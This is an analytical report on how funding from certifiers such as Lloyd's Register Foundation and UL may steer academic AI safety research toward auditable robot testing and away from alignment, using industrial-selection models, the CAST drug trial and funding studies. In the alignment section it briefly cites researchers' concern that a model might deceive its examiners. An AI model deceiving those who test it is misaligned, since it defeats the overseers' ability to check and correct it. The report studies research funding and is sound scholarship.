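# How assurance-industry funding shapes which AI safety questions academics study

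## The assurance industry, its money in universities, and what counts as steering research

The assurance industry consists of organisations paid to test, inspect, certify, classify or audit other organisations' products, systems and accounts, and the foundations that this business funds. It includes ship classification societies, product-testing laboratories and accounting firms. The industry now funds some university research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). For example, the *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* is a partnership between Lloyd's Register Foundation and the University of York in England, and Underwriters Laboratories (2022) set up a research hub with Northwestern University in Illinois.

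Some AI safety researchers work out how to show that a driverless car is safe enough to use, while others study whether a general AI model would deceive its makers. A certifier, a body that attests that a product or system meets a standard, can soon build a service on a method for checking cars, but it is less clear what it could sell based on research into deceptive models. This difference motivates the hypothesis that the industry's grants, and the staff it shares with universities, draw academics toward near-term risks of physical machines and away from the problem of making very capable AI systems do what people intend.

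### What certifiers sell, and to whom

Ship classification is the oldest branch of the assurance industry. Marine insurers who met at Lloyd's coffee house in London wanted an independent opinion of the ships they covered, and from the 1760s a committee graded each hull by letter and each ship's equipment as good, middling or bad. *Classification societies* (2022), an information paper from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), describes the modern service. A society publishes rules for the strength of the hull and the reliability of propulsion, steering and power. Its staff review the design plans, attend construction and watch the sea trials. If the ship complies, the society issues a certificate, and surveyors return on a five-year cycle. IACS members class more than 90% of the tonnage in international trade.

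When a classification society certifies a ship, it attests only that the ship complies with the society's own published rules. IACS warns readers not to take the certificate as "a warranty of safety, fitness for purpose or seaworthiness". Certifiers of other goods also compare a thing with a written criterion and report whether the two match, so they need a criterion before they can sell certification.

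Assurance companies' customers are usually the firms they examine. Shipowners pay classification societies, and the American testing company UL Solutions took in nearly $3.1 billion in 2025 from more than 80,000 customers whose products it tests and certifies or whom it advises. IACS, the classification societies' association, stresses that a society has no commercial interest in building, owning, operating or insuring ships. But *The changing role of classification societies in international shipping practice (2008)* argues that competition forces each society to heed the owner who pays it. Both points can be true, since a society with no stake in a ship may still want to keep its owner as a client. The usual worry is that inspectors will be lenient, but it matters more for research funding that a certifier gains whenever a new kind of product becomes certifiable.

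### Why the method has to come first

Classification societies based their rules on long experience with many types of ship, supplemented by research. AI has no comparable record, and this has been a problem for the European Union. Its AI Act, a law of 2024, places duties on "high-risk" systems. Companies were to show compliance largely by following harmonised standards, technical documents written for that purpose, but the standards were late. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, reports that consultations identified the missing standards as a bottleneck, along with delays in designating the bodies that assess conformity. According to the law firm Cooley, companies could not be sure how to demonstrate compliance at all. Under the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start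 only on 2 December 2027.

As no established standard existed for AI-based products, UL Solutions (2025) wrote its own criteria, UL 3115, published them on 31 October 2025 and launched a certification service three days later. In March, UL Solutions (2026) announced the first certificates, for an energy management system for data centres and a platform for running smart buildings. The company also said that month that its assessments confirmed the two products' robustness and reliability. In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Robert Slone, explained that it assesses one version of a product for one use at one point in time, and does not declare AI safe "in a broad sense". He also said that the service at the time consisted entirely of document review, with no physical testing, so the evidence for the products' robustness and reliability seems to have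 come from documents the customers submitted.

So certifiers have a commercial reason to want better methods. *Adapt, Transform, Thrive* (2025), a study of the sector by the audit and consulting firm EY, describes AI services as a significant opportunity that would require considerable investment, and finds that several of the larger testing companies have begun to build them. But two facts weaken the case that this motive influences universities. First, a certifier can write its own criteria and start selling without waiting for academics, as UL 3115 shows. Second, governments also want better methods. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives assurance "a vital role" in building confidence in AI, so an academic who turns to test methods may be responding to government demand. That demand may be premature. ICAEW, the English accountants' institute, notes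 in its account of the roadmap that standards set for such a young market may prove too static.

### How the money reaches universities

Lloyd's Register, which descends from the coffee-house committee, became a company limited by shares in 2012, and a charity, Lloyd's Register Foundation, took ownership of the shares, according to the foundation's own history. The change was meant to increase the money available for charity by improving the group's commercial operations, according to Imperial College London's *Lloyd's Register Foundation joined by The Lloyd's Register Educational Trust*.

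Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Report and financial statements 30 June 2025* (2025) shows how much of the foundation's money comes from Lloyd's Register Group, which it wholly owns. The group transferred £206.4 million of assets to the foundation as an endowment in 2012 and donates part of its profits. In the year to June 2025, the foundation received £5.0 million from the group and £8.0 million from its investments. A year earlier, the group gave £20.0 million out of a total of £29.6 million. The yearly gift therefore varies widely, and investment income steadies the total, although much of that income also comes from the group's original transfer. The Charity Commission's *Lloyd's Register Foundation* entry, in the official register of charities, shows a much larger income of £572 million for the year to June 2024, but nearly all of this is the group's trading income, of which the foundation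 can spend only the dividends it receives.

In law, then, the charity controls the company, but some of the same people work for both. Thomas Thune Andersen chairs both, and Lloyd's Register Foundation's *About us* names Matthias Altendorf as the next chair of both. Group employees go to the foundation on secondment, and the group's view as an industrial user helps inform the foundation's strategy. The chief executive approves grants, but those above £1 million also need approval from a committee and those above £2 million from the full board, so the largest awards go before a board whose chair also chairs the certifier. According to the accounts, that board "takes into consideration the commercial and reputational interests of the Trading Group". Directors of any parent organisation would ordinarily do the same. The statement is evidence of a motive, but it does not tie any particular grant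 to the group's business.

The American ownership chain has one more link. According to UL Solutions' *Proxy Statement* for its May 2026 shareholders' meeting, the nonprofit UL Research Institutes is the sole member (roughly, the sole owner) of a second nonprofit, UL Standards & Engagement. That nonprofit holds about 94.1% of the votes in UL Solutions, the testing business, which trades on the New York Stock Exchange. UL Research Institutes, whose legal name is Underwriters Laboratories, committed $1.8 billion from the testing business's special dividends to safety research and standards, and listed AI and autonomous systems among the risks it would study (Underwriters Laboratories, 2022). It also gave the standards body the task of turning research into "practical and measurable standards".

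One family of organisations thus does research, writes standards and sells certificates, and its boards overlap. UL Solutions' *James M. Shannon, Chairman of the Board of Directors* lists Shannon as chair of the company, chair of UL Standards & Engagement and trustee of UL Research Institutes. UL Research Institutes chose George Williams, who sits on UL Solutions' board, as its chair.

Companies and universities also share staff. An embedded researcher works in a university while a company pays, employs or seconds them, or the reverse. Slone, for instance, is affiliated faculty at the University of Notre Dame and also works at UL Solutions. Such a title can mean being at the university every week or giving one lecture a year, so the number of affiliations would be a poor measure of influence.

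### Downstream safety, upstream safety and alignment

Downstream safety is the safety of a system in a particular use, which engineers analyse through its hazards and failures. For example, a robot that helps care home residents out of bed might grip too hard, drop someone, or fail to notice a person on the floor. For each hazard, an engineer sets a limit, such as a maximum force, and tests the robot against it. The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An outside assessor can then check the argument for flaws. The robot is an embodied system, a machine that acts physically, like a car, a ship or a medical device.

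Upstream safety is the safety of a general AI model, which researchers analyse through its capabilities and behaviour before anyone has settled on a use. The same language model may draft letters, write software and answer patients' questions, so its developers cannot inspect a single setting or list every hazard. They ask instead what the model can do and how it tends to act, for example whether it will explain how to make a dangerous chemical if a user phrases the request cleverly.

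Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe two difficulties that bear on auditing. The first is that many researchers doubt that observing a model's behaviour can provide the necessary guarantees, partly because the model might deceive its examiners. The second is that as models become more capable than their supervisors, it becomes harder to judge their work directly and to tell whether supervision has removed an unwanted behaviour. An auditor needs a stated criterion and evidence that an outsider can inspect, and alignment researchers are still looking for both.

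"Downstream" and "auditable" mean different things, though. A question is auditable if an outside party can check its answer against a stated criterion. For example, whether a language model reveals a known recipe for a poison is an auditable question about upstream safety. No certifier could easily settle the downstream question of whether a care robot leaves residents lonelier. A certifier that paid for standard tests of general models would favour auditable questions without favouring questions about robots.

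A move from alignment to robots isn't necessarily a loss either. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety should include any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, and that people should judge each project on its merits. On that view, the steering claim describes a change in the field, and showing that the change is bad requires a separate argument about which harms are larger or more neglected.

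### What counts as steering

Who pays for research can affect it in two ways. An outcome effect changes the results or conclusions of studies, while an agenda effect changes which questions academics study. Suppose a certifier funds a trial of a new test for robot grippers. If the team makes the test look more reliable than an unsponsored team would, that is an outcome effect. If the team runs the trial without bias, but would have spent those three years on another problem without the grant, that is an agenda effect. Other scientists can catch a biased result by repeating the trial, but they can't detect an agenda effect by reading the published paper, because it doesn't show what the team would otherwise have studied.

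Funding shapes research agendas through selection or redirection. In selection, a sponsor funds researchers who already work on what it wants, so they grow in number and output. In redirection, funding makes a researcher change topic. The University of York's programme with Lloyd's Register Foundation looks like selection. York's announcement described the work as building on 30 years of its own research and training, and named John McDermid, an established specialist in the safety of systems and software, as leader (University of York, 2017). The grant did not have to change McDermid's interests. But a study of professors alone would miss any redirection of doctoral students, who may have joined because the group was hiring and might otherwise have studied something else.

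Paper counts can also mislead because a topic's share can fall without any drop in the work done on it. A field might publish 100 papers a year on alignment and 100 on certifying robots. If new money triples the robot papers to 300 and the alignment papers stay at 100, alignment's share drops from a half to a quarter, though the field produces as much alignment work as before. Displacement is a fall in the amount of work on one question because money or people went to another. In this example, it would occur if alignment fell to 70 papers because some alignment researchers moved to robots. In a growing field, displacement can occur even as the number of alignment papers rises, since alignment might have reached 150 papers without the new money but reached only 120 with it.

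### The steering claim in four steps

The full claim is true only if steps 1, 2 and 4 below are all true. Step 3 would make the effect larger, but the claim could be true without it.

1. *Certifiers prefer auditable questions.* The best evidence would be their rejections. Lloyd's Register Foundation's trustees receive a detailed report on applications, grants and refusals; if proposals on test methods succeed there more often than equally good proposals on open-ended theory, the step gains support. Equal success rates would count against it. So, more mildly, does some of what the foundation already pays for, such as a worldwide poll on how people perceive risk, from which nobody can issue a certificate. Even a clear preference would not prove a commercial motive, because the foundation's charitable purpose is to secure "high technical standards", and its trustees would have to pursue that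 if they owned no ship classifier.

2. *Their money changes what academics do.* Researchers who narrowly won a grant offer a fair comparison with those who narrowly missed one. If the winners drift toward auditable topics, that is redirection; if they keep their topics but their groups grow faster, that is selection. The step fails if the unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere and did much the same work.

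3. *Embedded staff add to the change.* To test this, one would compare groups with similar grants, some with shared staff and some without. Timing matters as well, since a company may place its people in a group that has already turned to the company's problems. A larger shift in the groups with shared staff, beginning after the staff arrive, would support the step. Equal shifts would count against it, as would signs that influence mostly runs the other way, with academics on secondment bringing alignment questions into the certifier.

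4. *Alignment research is smaller as a result.* A falling share will not do as evidence. Support would have to come from people, posts or doctoral places that moved from alignment to assurance after the grants arrived, or from slower growth in alignment work at universities with certifier money than at similar universities without it. The step would fail if the recipients were safety engineers who would never have worked on alignment, or if other funders stood ready to pay anyone who wanted to.

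## Models of how funding changes a field without changing any scientist's mind

A sponsor can change what a whole field concludes by funding only researchers who already work the way it likes, even if none of them changes methods for the money. The philosophers Holman and Bruner called this mechanism industrial selection in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017). Their mathematical model of it is based on an episode in medicine in which drug companies backed sincere scientists and a great many patients died.

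### Heart-rhythm drugs and the CAST trial

Some heart attack survivors develop extra, irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. In 1979 the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed that suppressing these beats might save lives. He also warned that the drugs could make a patient's rhythm worse and that most patients needed no treatment. His group therefore treated only high-risk patients and judged drugs by whether patients survived. Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, judged the drugs by whether the irregular beats stopped. This was a surrogate endpoint, a measurable stand-in for the outcome that matters. Studies using it took days or weeks, while survival studies took years and cost far more.

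Drug companies went to Morganroth and Winkle. They also convened a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate such drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker called measuring cardiac deaths "unreasonably expensive". When Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who went on counting heartbeats kept their funding, published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels. According to Holman and Bruner, Morganroth's views did not change after he began working with industry. By the mid-1980s, even researchers without industry money were counting heartbeats.

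The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) finally tested whether suppressing irregular heartbeats, the stand-in, improved survival. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an entry in a trial registry, records that 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. Doctors first tried patients on encainide, flecainide or moricizine. Only the roughly three-quarters of patients whose irregular beats the drug suppressed went on to the randomised comparison with a placebo.

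| Comparison | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide, first report | 56 of 730 died (7.7%) | 22 of 725 died (3.0%) |
| Encainide or flecainide, final count | 63 of 755 died (8.3%) | 26 of 743 died (3.5%) |
| Moricizine, first 14 days | 17 of 665 died or had a cardiac arrest | 3 of 660 died or had a cardiac arrest |

The first row comes from the CAST investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989), which announced the end of the encainide and flecainide arms. The second comes from NEJM Journal Watch (1991). The moricizine arm ran until August 1991. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports that in the long-term phase of that arm, 49 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest because of an arrhythmia, compared with 42 on placebo, a difference small enough to be chance. Holman and Bruner cite an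 estimate that drugs of this type killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

The US government supported CAST, and many industry-funded researchers helped lead it. The companies' money may have delayed the discovery by years, but the people they had funded were willing to run the trial that proved them wrong.

### The model, step by step

It is hard to tell from the history alone whether money also affected how the funded cardiologists read their data. Holman and Bruner excluded that possibility from their simulation, in which researchers want only the truth and funding does not affect their judgement. Each simulated community has 20 members, who choose between giving a drug and withholding it. Withholding it is better, because it succeeds 50% of the time and the drug succeeds 45% of the time. The researchers do not know this and try to find out.

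1. In each round, every researcher tests the option they currently think better. They start out running between 50 and 100 trials a round, some more than others.
2. Researchers differ in what they count as success, as the cardiologists did. Holman and Bruner give each one a personal success rate for each option, drawn from a normal distribution around the true rate. The variance of that distribution, σ², stands for the diversity of methods in the field.
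3. Everyone updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. They use their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
4. The sponsor funds anyone whose personal success rate for the drug exceeds the true rate by more than a threshold, T. With T at 0.03, the cut-off is 48%. Each funded researcher can then run F extra trials a round.
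5. In each round there is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves. The newcomer learns their methods from an existing member, and the more trials a member runs, the more likely the newcomer is to learn from them.

The last step can make a temporary advantage permanent. Suppose that 19 researchers remain after a departure, that each would run 75 trials unaided, and that the sponsor pays five of them to run 100 more each. The sponsor's funding then raises the newcomer's chance of learning from one of those five from 26% to 45%.

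Even without a sponsor, a community with diverse methods often settles on the worse option because some members' methods favour it. Sponsorship makes this more likely, and larger payments make it more likely still. If all researchers use the same method, a sponsor can't favour one method over another by choosing whom to fund. Researchers change their minds about the drug because they see more results from funded colleagues, but none of them changes method.

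Holman and Bruner then added to their model a public agency that funds productive researchers. When the agency counted industry-funded trials when measuring productivity, it made the bias worse, because the researchers the sponsor favoured also qualified for public money. When it ignored those trials, the community did much better. The first policy seems closer to real life, because many of the industry-funded heart researchers also held grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

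### A sponsor that has to learn whom to fund

The sponsor in Holman and Bruner's model knows every researcher's success rate exactly, which no real company does. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection*, suspected that this assumption produced the result. In their version, the sponsor learns by trial and error over 400 rounds with 100 researchers. It funds someone, sees whether the findings suit it, and becomes more or less likely to fund that person again. Half the time it chooses at random, because a sponsor that never experiments commits too early to the wrong people.

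To the authors' surprise, the sponsor could still prevent the researchers from agreeing on the truth, and it did so more easily when their methods were more diverse. Adding a second funder that gave out money at random weakened the effect. The authors therefore suggest trying funding lotteries, probably among proposals that have already passed a quality check. They also doubt that a public agency could ignore industry-funded work, as Holman and Bruner recommend, since researchers often disclose their funding badly. But the sponsor in the model can fund as many researchers as it likes in every round, and a foundation with a fixed budget might have much less effect.

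Regulation could also limit industrial selection. Beyermann argues in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science* that rules on which medicines may enter the market do this by restricting the diversity of methods. A technical standard for AI products might do the same if the sponsor had no hand in writing it. But the heart-drug companies chose who would chair the discussion of the FDA's criteria, and the UL organisations both write standards and pay for research.

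### From methods to topics

In the heart-drug case, both camps asked whether the drugs worked, and the money affected the answer, which is an outcome effect. An agenda effect requires a sponsor to select by topic, a small extension of the same idea. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) gives the example of Wilhelm Hueper, a cancer researcher who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. The tobacco industry supported his work because it gave people something other than cigarettes to blame.

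*Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) explains why accurate research of this kind can mislead even a perfectly rational reader. In the paper's example, you think there is a 50% chance that you have a cold, and then you start sneezing, which raises the chance to about 65%. Learning that the pollen count is high should lower it again, because pollen may explain the sneezing. Similarly, good evidence that inactivity causes obesity gives people a reason to blame sugary drinks less, and Coca-Cola has funded a good deal of research on exercise.

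*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) applies both ideas to technology companies. They point out that Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on labels and prompts that discourage users from sharing falsehoods, which directs attention to users' behaviour and away from the design of the platforms. This is consistent with industrial distraction, but also with companies simply paying for remedies they could easily try. The published studies cannot show which explanation is correct.

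A certifier has less reason than a tobacco company to distract anyone, since it does not make the AI models whose dangers alignment researchers study. But it could still shape the field through selection, without wanting to hide anything, by preferring to fund research it can use. O'Connor and Freeborn note that ordinary social forces, such as scientists' values, can skew what the public learns without anyone intending it.

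Applying Holman and Bruner's model to topics instead of methods also removes part of its mechanism. Their researchers influence one another because they all test the same two options. But a trial of a robot's grip gives no evidence about whether a language model will deceive its developers, so alignment researchers have no reason to change their beliefs when they read it. The mechanism then works only through growth, as the funded group publishes more, hires more and trains more students.

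### Two groups of 50 researchers

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 50 researchers work on different questions, and a sponsor's money lets one group grow by 20% each round.

| Round | Funded group, new money | Funded group's share of the field | Other group, new money | Other group, total fixed at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 60 | 55% | 50 | 45 |
| 2 | 72 | 59% | 50 | 41 |
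| 3 | 86 | 63% | 50 | 37 |
| 4 | 104 | 67% | 50 | 33 |
| 5 | 124 | 71% | 50 | 29 |

If the money is new, the funded group has about 124 members after five rounds, or 71% of the field, and the other group still has all 50 of its members. The last column shows a field with only 100 posts, where the funded group gains the same relative advantage each round. There, the funded group reaches 71 members by taking posts from the other group, which is left with about 29.

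The shares are the same in both cases, so if the other group worked on alignment, its falling share would not show whether it had lost 21 researchers or none.

### When rewards for measured work reduce other work

Selection leaves each researcher's topic unchanged, while redirection requires researchers to move their own time from one question to another. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), sets out when people do this. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

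In their model, an employer can measure effort on basic skills, with some error, but cannot measure effort on higher-order thinking at all. The teacher receives a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. Provided the teacher does some of both kinds of work, the best bonus rate is:

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured effort, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured effort. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each kind of effort becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it. C₁₂, the crucial term, describes how much doing more of one kind makes the other more burdensome. In the denominator, r is the teacher's dislike of risk and σ² is the error in the test scores (σ² does not refer to diversity of methods in this formula).

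To see the effect of C₁₂, suppose r is zero and B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ all equal 1. The best bonus rate is then 1 − C₁₂. If the two kinds of work don't affect each other, C₁₂ is 0 and the rate is 1. If they compete for the teacher's energy and C₁₂ is 0.5, the rate falls to 0.5, because a larger bonus would pull too much effort away from the unmeasured work. If each makes the other easier and C₁₂ is −0.5, the rate rises to 1.5.

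A homeowner who rewards a builder for finishing on time may get hasty work, because the builder can freely shift attention from quality, which is hard to measure, to speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage with no bonus is best if the job is worthless without some attention to quality.

A certifier's grants could affect researchers in the same way, if tests and reports helped them win the next grant and open-ended theory did not. But the prediction fails if the two kinds of work help each other. An engineer who spends months testing a learned controller might learn more about how learned systems go wrong in general, and so do more research on that question. The prediction also fails if different people do the two jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend this arrangement, with easily measured tasks given to one worker and the rest to another. A university with separate testing and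 alignment groups already works this way, so rewards for testing will not take time from alignment unless people change groups.

Researchers may also care enough about a question to work on it unpaid. The model allows for this because it assumes that workers enjoy their work up to a point and will do some of it for a fixed wage. A salaried professor with a strong interest in alignment may keep studying it regardless of what the certifier rewards.

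Unlike bonuses, grants usually pay for work in advance and often commit a researcher's hours to a named project. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyze a similar arrangement, showing that an employer can restrict a worker's outside activities instead of paying a bonus. A grant that takes up most of a researcher's week could likewise crowd out alignment work without rewarding results. However, the evidence they cite concerns salespeople and fast-food managers, and finding out how far scientists will change their research for money would require experiments on scientists.

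### Michael Power on making things auditable

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that some work is measurable and some is not. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that organisations change their activities so that auditors can check them. An auditor can seldom observe directly whether a hospital practises good medicine or a university does good research, so the organisation writes down objectives, keeps records and sets up internal controls, and the auditor examines those. Power described two ways this can go wrong. In colonisation, the audit's values take over the work, as when academics write whatever a research assessment counts. In decoupling, staff produce paperwork for the auditor and otherwise carry on as before.

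If Power is right, certifiers' money could change alignment research without shrinking it. Nobody yet knows how to audit whether a model pursues its developers' aims. It is much easier to check whether the developers have a documented process for testing this, and UL Solutions' certification service for AI products at first involved only a review of documents. If alignment researchers moved from the first question to the second, a count of alignment papers would show no decline.

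The accounting scholars Christopher Humphrey and David Owen criticised Power's thesis in *Debating the 'Power' of Audit* (2000), questioning whether auditing itself caused changes that owed much to the wider spread of performance measurement. Applied to AI safety research, their criticism would mean looking at governments and universities as well as certifiers. The thesis is also hard to test because it covers both outcomes, colonisation if people change their work to suit the auditor and decoupling if they don't. A critic therefore needs to know in advance which one Power would expect.

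Making something checkable is not always a loss, either. Cardiologists went wrong by relying on irregular heartbeats, which were cheaper to measure than deaths. CAST's investigators corrected the error with the more expensive measure, counting deaths, which an outsider can verify at least as easily. Research that turned part of alignment into a question with a checkable answer could be a great advance, provided people could still learn what they wanted to know from the answer.

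### What would have to be measured

Such models establish that a process could happen. Weatherall and colleagues claim a little more for theirs, which they call "how-potentially" models, meaning that they are realistic enough to explore processes that could really occur. But their case about tobacco also rests on historians' work with the industry's internal documents. For certifiers and AI safety there is far less history to lean on, so the argument depends on the size of a few quantities:

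- How strongly do certifiers prefer auditable questions? This corresponds to Holman and Bruner's threshold.
- How many researchers and students does a grant add, after subtracting those the group would have paid for with other money? This is the counterpart of F, the extra trials.
- How many doctoral students stay with their supervisor's topic after they leave? Holman and Bruner's newcomers keep the methods they inherit for as long as they stay in the field. If real students often switch, the effect of a grant will fade.
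- Do public funders reward groups for output that certifiers paid for? If so, a small private grant could have a large effect.
- When researchers take a certifier's grant, does their other work fall, stay level or rise? The answer would show whether the two kinds of work compete, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction requires.

Estimating displacement also requires knowing what the funded group's recruits would have done otherwise. In the new-money illustration, the group hired 74 people. If one in 20 of them would otherwise have gone into alignment, alignment got about four fewer recruits, although nobody left it. If half would have, it got 37 fewer.

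## Experiments and funding shocks that measure how money moves researchers

Established medical researchers in the United States will change topics for money, but even a small change takes about four times the usual funding. Myers (2020) estimated this in *The Elasticity of Science* from how scientists responded to government calls for research on particular subjects. If the same holds for AI safety, it would be far cheaper for certifiers to pay people who already test robots than to pay alignment researchers to switch.

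### What it costs to move a scientist

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, lets scientists propose almost any project that might improve health. It also issues targeted calls, which set money aside for work on stated topics. A targeted call resembles a sponsor's offer, and Myers could see which scientists applied. The calls varied in how much money they offered and in how close their topics were to each scientist's past work. Myers used these differences to work out how much more money a call had to offer to attract scientists whose past work was further from its topic. The data covered grant applications from 2002 to 2009, according to the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group.

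To measure distance, Myers compared the text of each call with a scientist's earlier publications, using an algorithm for finding related medical articles. For two documents a and b, the similarity score is:

Sim(a, b) = Σⱼ w(j, a) × w(j, b), where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1/f(j))

The sum runs over all topics j. λ(j, x) grows with the number of times topic j appears in document x, and f(j) is how common the topic is in the whole literature. The rarity term enters once for each document, so a shared topic that is 100 times rarer adds 100 times as much to the score. For example, a shared mention of the Zika virus raises two papers' score much more than a shared mention of patients, which barely changes it.

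Myers's unit of distance is one standard deviation of these scores among NIH applications. For example, a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys would stay unusually close to that work if it next tested a dengue vaccine in the same species. Testing a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus (SIV) in those monkeys would be a move of average distance. The two projects' distances from the Zika work differ by one standard deviation, and Myers estimates that the team would need four times the expected NIH funding to choose the SIV project as readily as the dengue project.

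An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price at an extra $1 million a year, which implies a starting level of about $330,000 a year. The published abstract omits the dollar figure, so the ratio is safer to use. The American Economic Association, which publishes the journal, highlights a chart showing that similarity to past work affects who applies much more than the size of the fund does.

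Changing topics is hard partly because it can require new equipment, and a single laboratory instrument often costs more than $100,000. Scientists also lose the benefit of what they already know. In support of this, *The pivot penalty in research* (2025) reports that larger changes of topic bring lower publication success and less impact, across fields and career stages. Gautheron (2023) found that the effort of learning a new area affects where physicists move.

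A private sponsor might have to pay less or more than Myers estimated to change what scientists study. NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill gaps where the agency had no active grants. If they put the most money where scientists were least keen to go, scientists would look less responsive to money than they really are. But Congress also asks for research on particular diseases, and its requests tend to follow scientific opportunity, which could make scientists look more responsive than they are.

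### Why the price favours selection

If each small move cost an extra $1 million a year, Lloyd's Register Foundation's entire income of £13.0 million for the year to June 2025 would pay for fewer than 20 of them. Funding engineers who already write safety cases does not require this extra money. Moving from alignment theory to testing robot grippers would also be a much larger change than switching between two monkey vaccines, and Myers did not estimate what a move that large would cost.

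Redirecting researchers might still cost less than this suggests. Myers's fourfold figure refers to expected funding, the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. Applicants to targeted NIH calls had about a one-in-five chance, according to the American Council on Science and Health. A foundation that invited a single group to apply and was almost certain to fund it could therefore offer nearly five times the expected funding with a grant of ordinary size.

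New doctoral students are another exception, because Myers measured how far scientists would move from their published work, and these students have none. A funded place in a testing group could set a student's topic for years without any premium.

However, scientists can describe old work in new words, and Myers measured only what applicants proposed, not what they did afterwards. An alignment researcher might add a few paragraphs about certification to win a grant and then carry on as before, which Power would call decoupling. The money would then have changed the research less than the application suggests.

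### When public money falls and private money replaces part of it

Private funders can also gain influence without luring anyone, if public money disappears. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) followed about 18,000 people who worked on research grants at 22 US universities between 2001 and 2017. It identified 61 narrow federal programmes whose funding fell by at least 40% in one year and later recovered, and compared them with 210 that never had such a cut.

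About 1,300 of the researchers had relied on one of the 61 programmes for more than half of their funding. Babina and colleagues compared how these researchers' work changed after the cut with how the work of the other 16,700 changed. The cuts typically happened because the government favoured another programme that year, so they are unlikely to reflect a field running out of ideas.

| Outcome for affected researchers | Change after the cut |
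|---|---|
| Federal funding | −28% |
| Total funding | −14% |
| Private funding, in fields that usually attract some | +29% |
| All publications | −15% |
| Basic publications | −26% |
| Applied publications | −3%, small enough to be chance |
| Publications that patents later cited | +29% |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | roughly doubled |
| Chance of founding a high-tech company | −80% |

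Applied work became a larger share of these researchers' publications, mostly because they published less basic work. That decline began with a government funding cut, and private sponsors then made up part of the shortfall. The results can't show what would have happened if private money had arrived while public money stayed the same. In that situation, certifiers could displace alignment research only through their own spending.

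The effect of having less money is also hard to separate from the effect of having a different funder. Babina and colleagues think the source of the money mattered, partly because patents increased while publications fell. They found that when a company owned a patent, that company had funded the research in over 40% of cases, compared with 1.6% expected by chance. Companies often write patent rights into their contracts with universities. A certifier's charity might have little interest in owning patents, so this mechanism may be weaker in AI safety.

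The publication results are also limited to PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and the measure of applied work relies on clinical vocabulary. When the researchers change their assumptions about how people's results are correlated, the fall in basic papers remains statistically significant, but the overall fall in publications does not. Basic work is also not always hard to audit, since a basic laboratory measurement can be easy to check.

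After a funding cut, an affected researcher's chance of working at a university fell by about 30%. Gross's *Retreating from Science* describes a similar pattern after US military funding for university research fell nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s. Early-career scientists who had held military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry. The number of new PhDs also fell.

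Private money may help cause the public cuts. When the US government reduced its defence research agency's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million in 2004, it cited higher corporate funding as one reason. If a government used certifiers' spending on AI safety to justify cutting its own, alignment research could lose public money without certifiers having to outbid it. Babina and colleagues mention the 2004 decision only as background and do not test how often corporate funding leads to public cuts.

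### Breadth and theory in plant biology

The sociologist James Evans examined a question closer to the difference between testing and theory, asking whether companies encourage scientists to explore widely instead of explaining things deeply. Evans used fieldwork and archival data to study research on *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a relative of mustard that many plant biologists use as a model organism. According to AcaWiki's *Industry collaboration and theory in academic science*, Evans predicted that industry collaboration would make the web of scientific findings looser, while government funding would make it denser and push academics toward confirming existing ideas. Evans expected these effects to be strongest for high-status scientists.

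Evans concluded that "governments reward replication; companies enable novelty", according to *Industry collaboration enhances academic science, sociologist finds* (2010), the University of Chicago's announcement of his research. Companies paid for research in little-explored areas, while governments paid for refinements in areas where many scientists already worked. Evans saw the two kinds of funding as mostly complementary, but warned that if government support shrank, science could lose theoretical understanding and careful confirmation.

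This is weaker evidence of causation than a funding cut provides. Companies choose their academic partners and may prefer biologists who already explore widely. If so, the pattern would partly reflect selection, and the same scientists might have explored just as widely with government grants.

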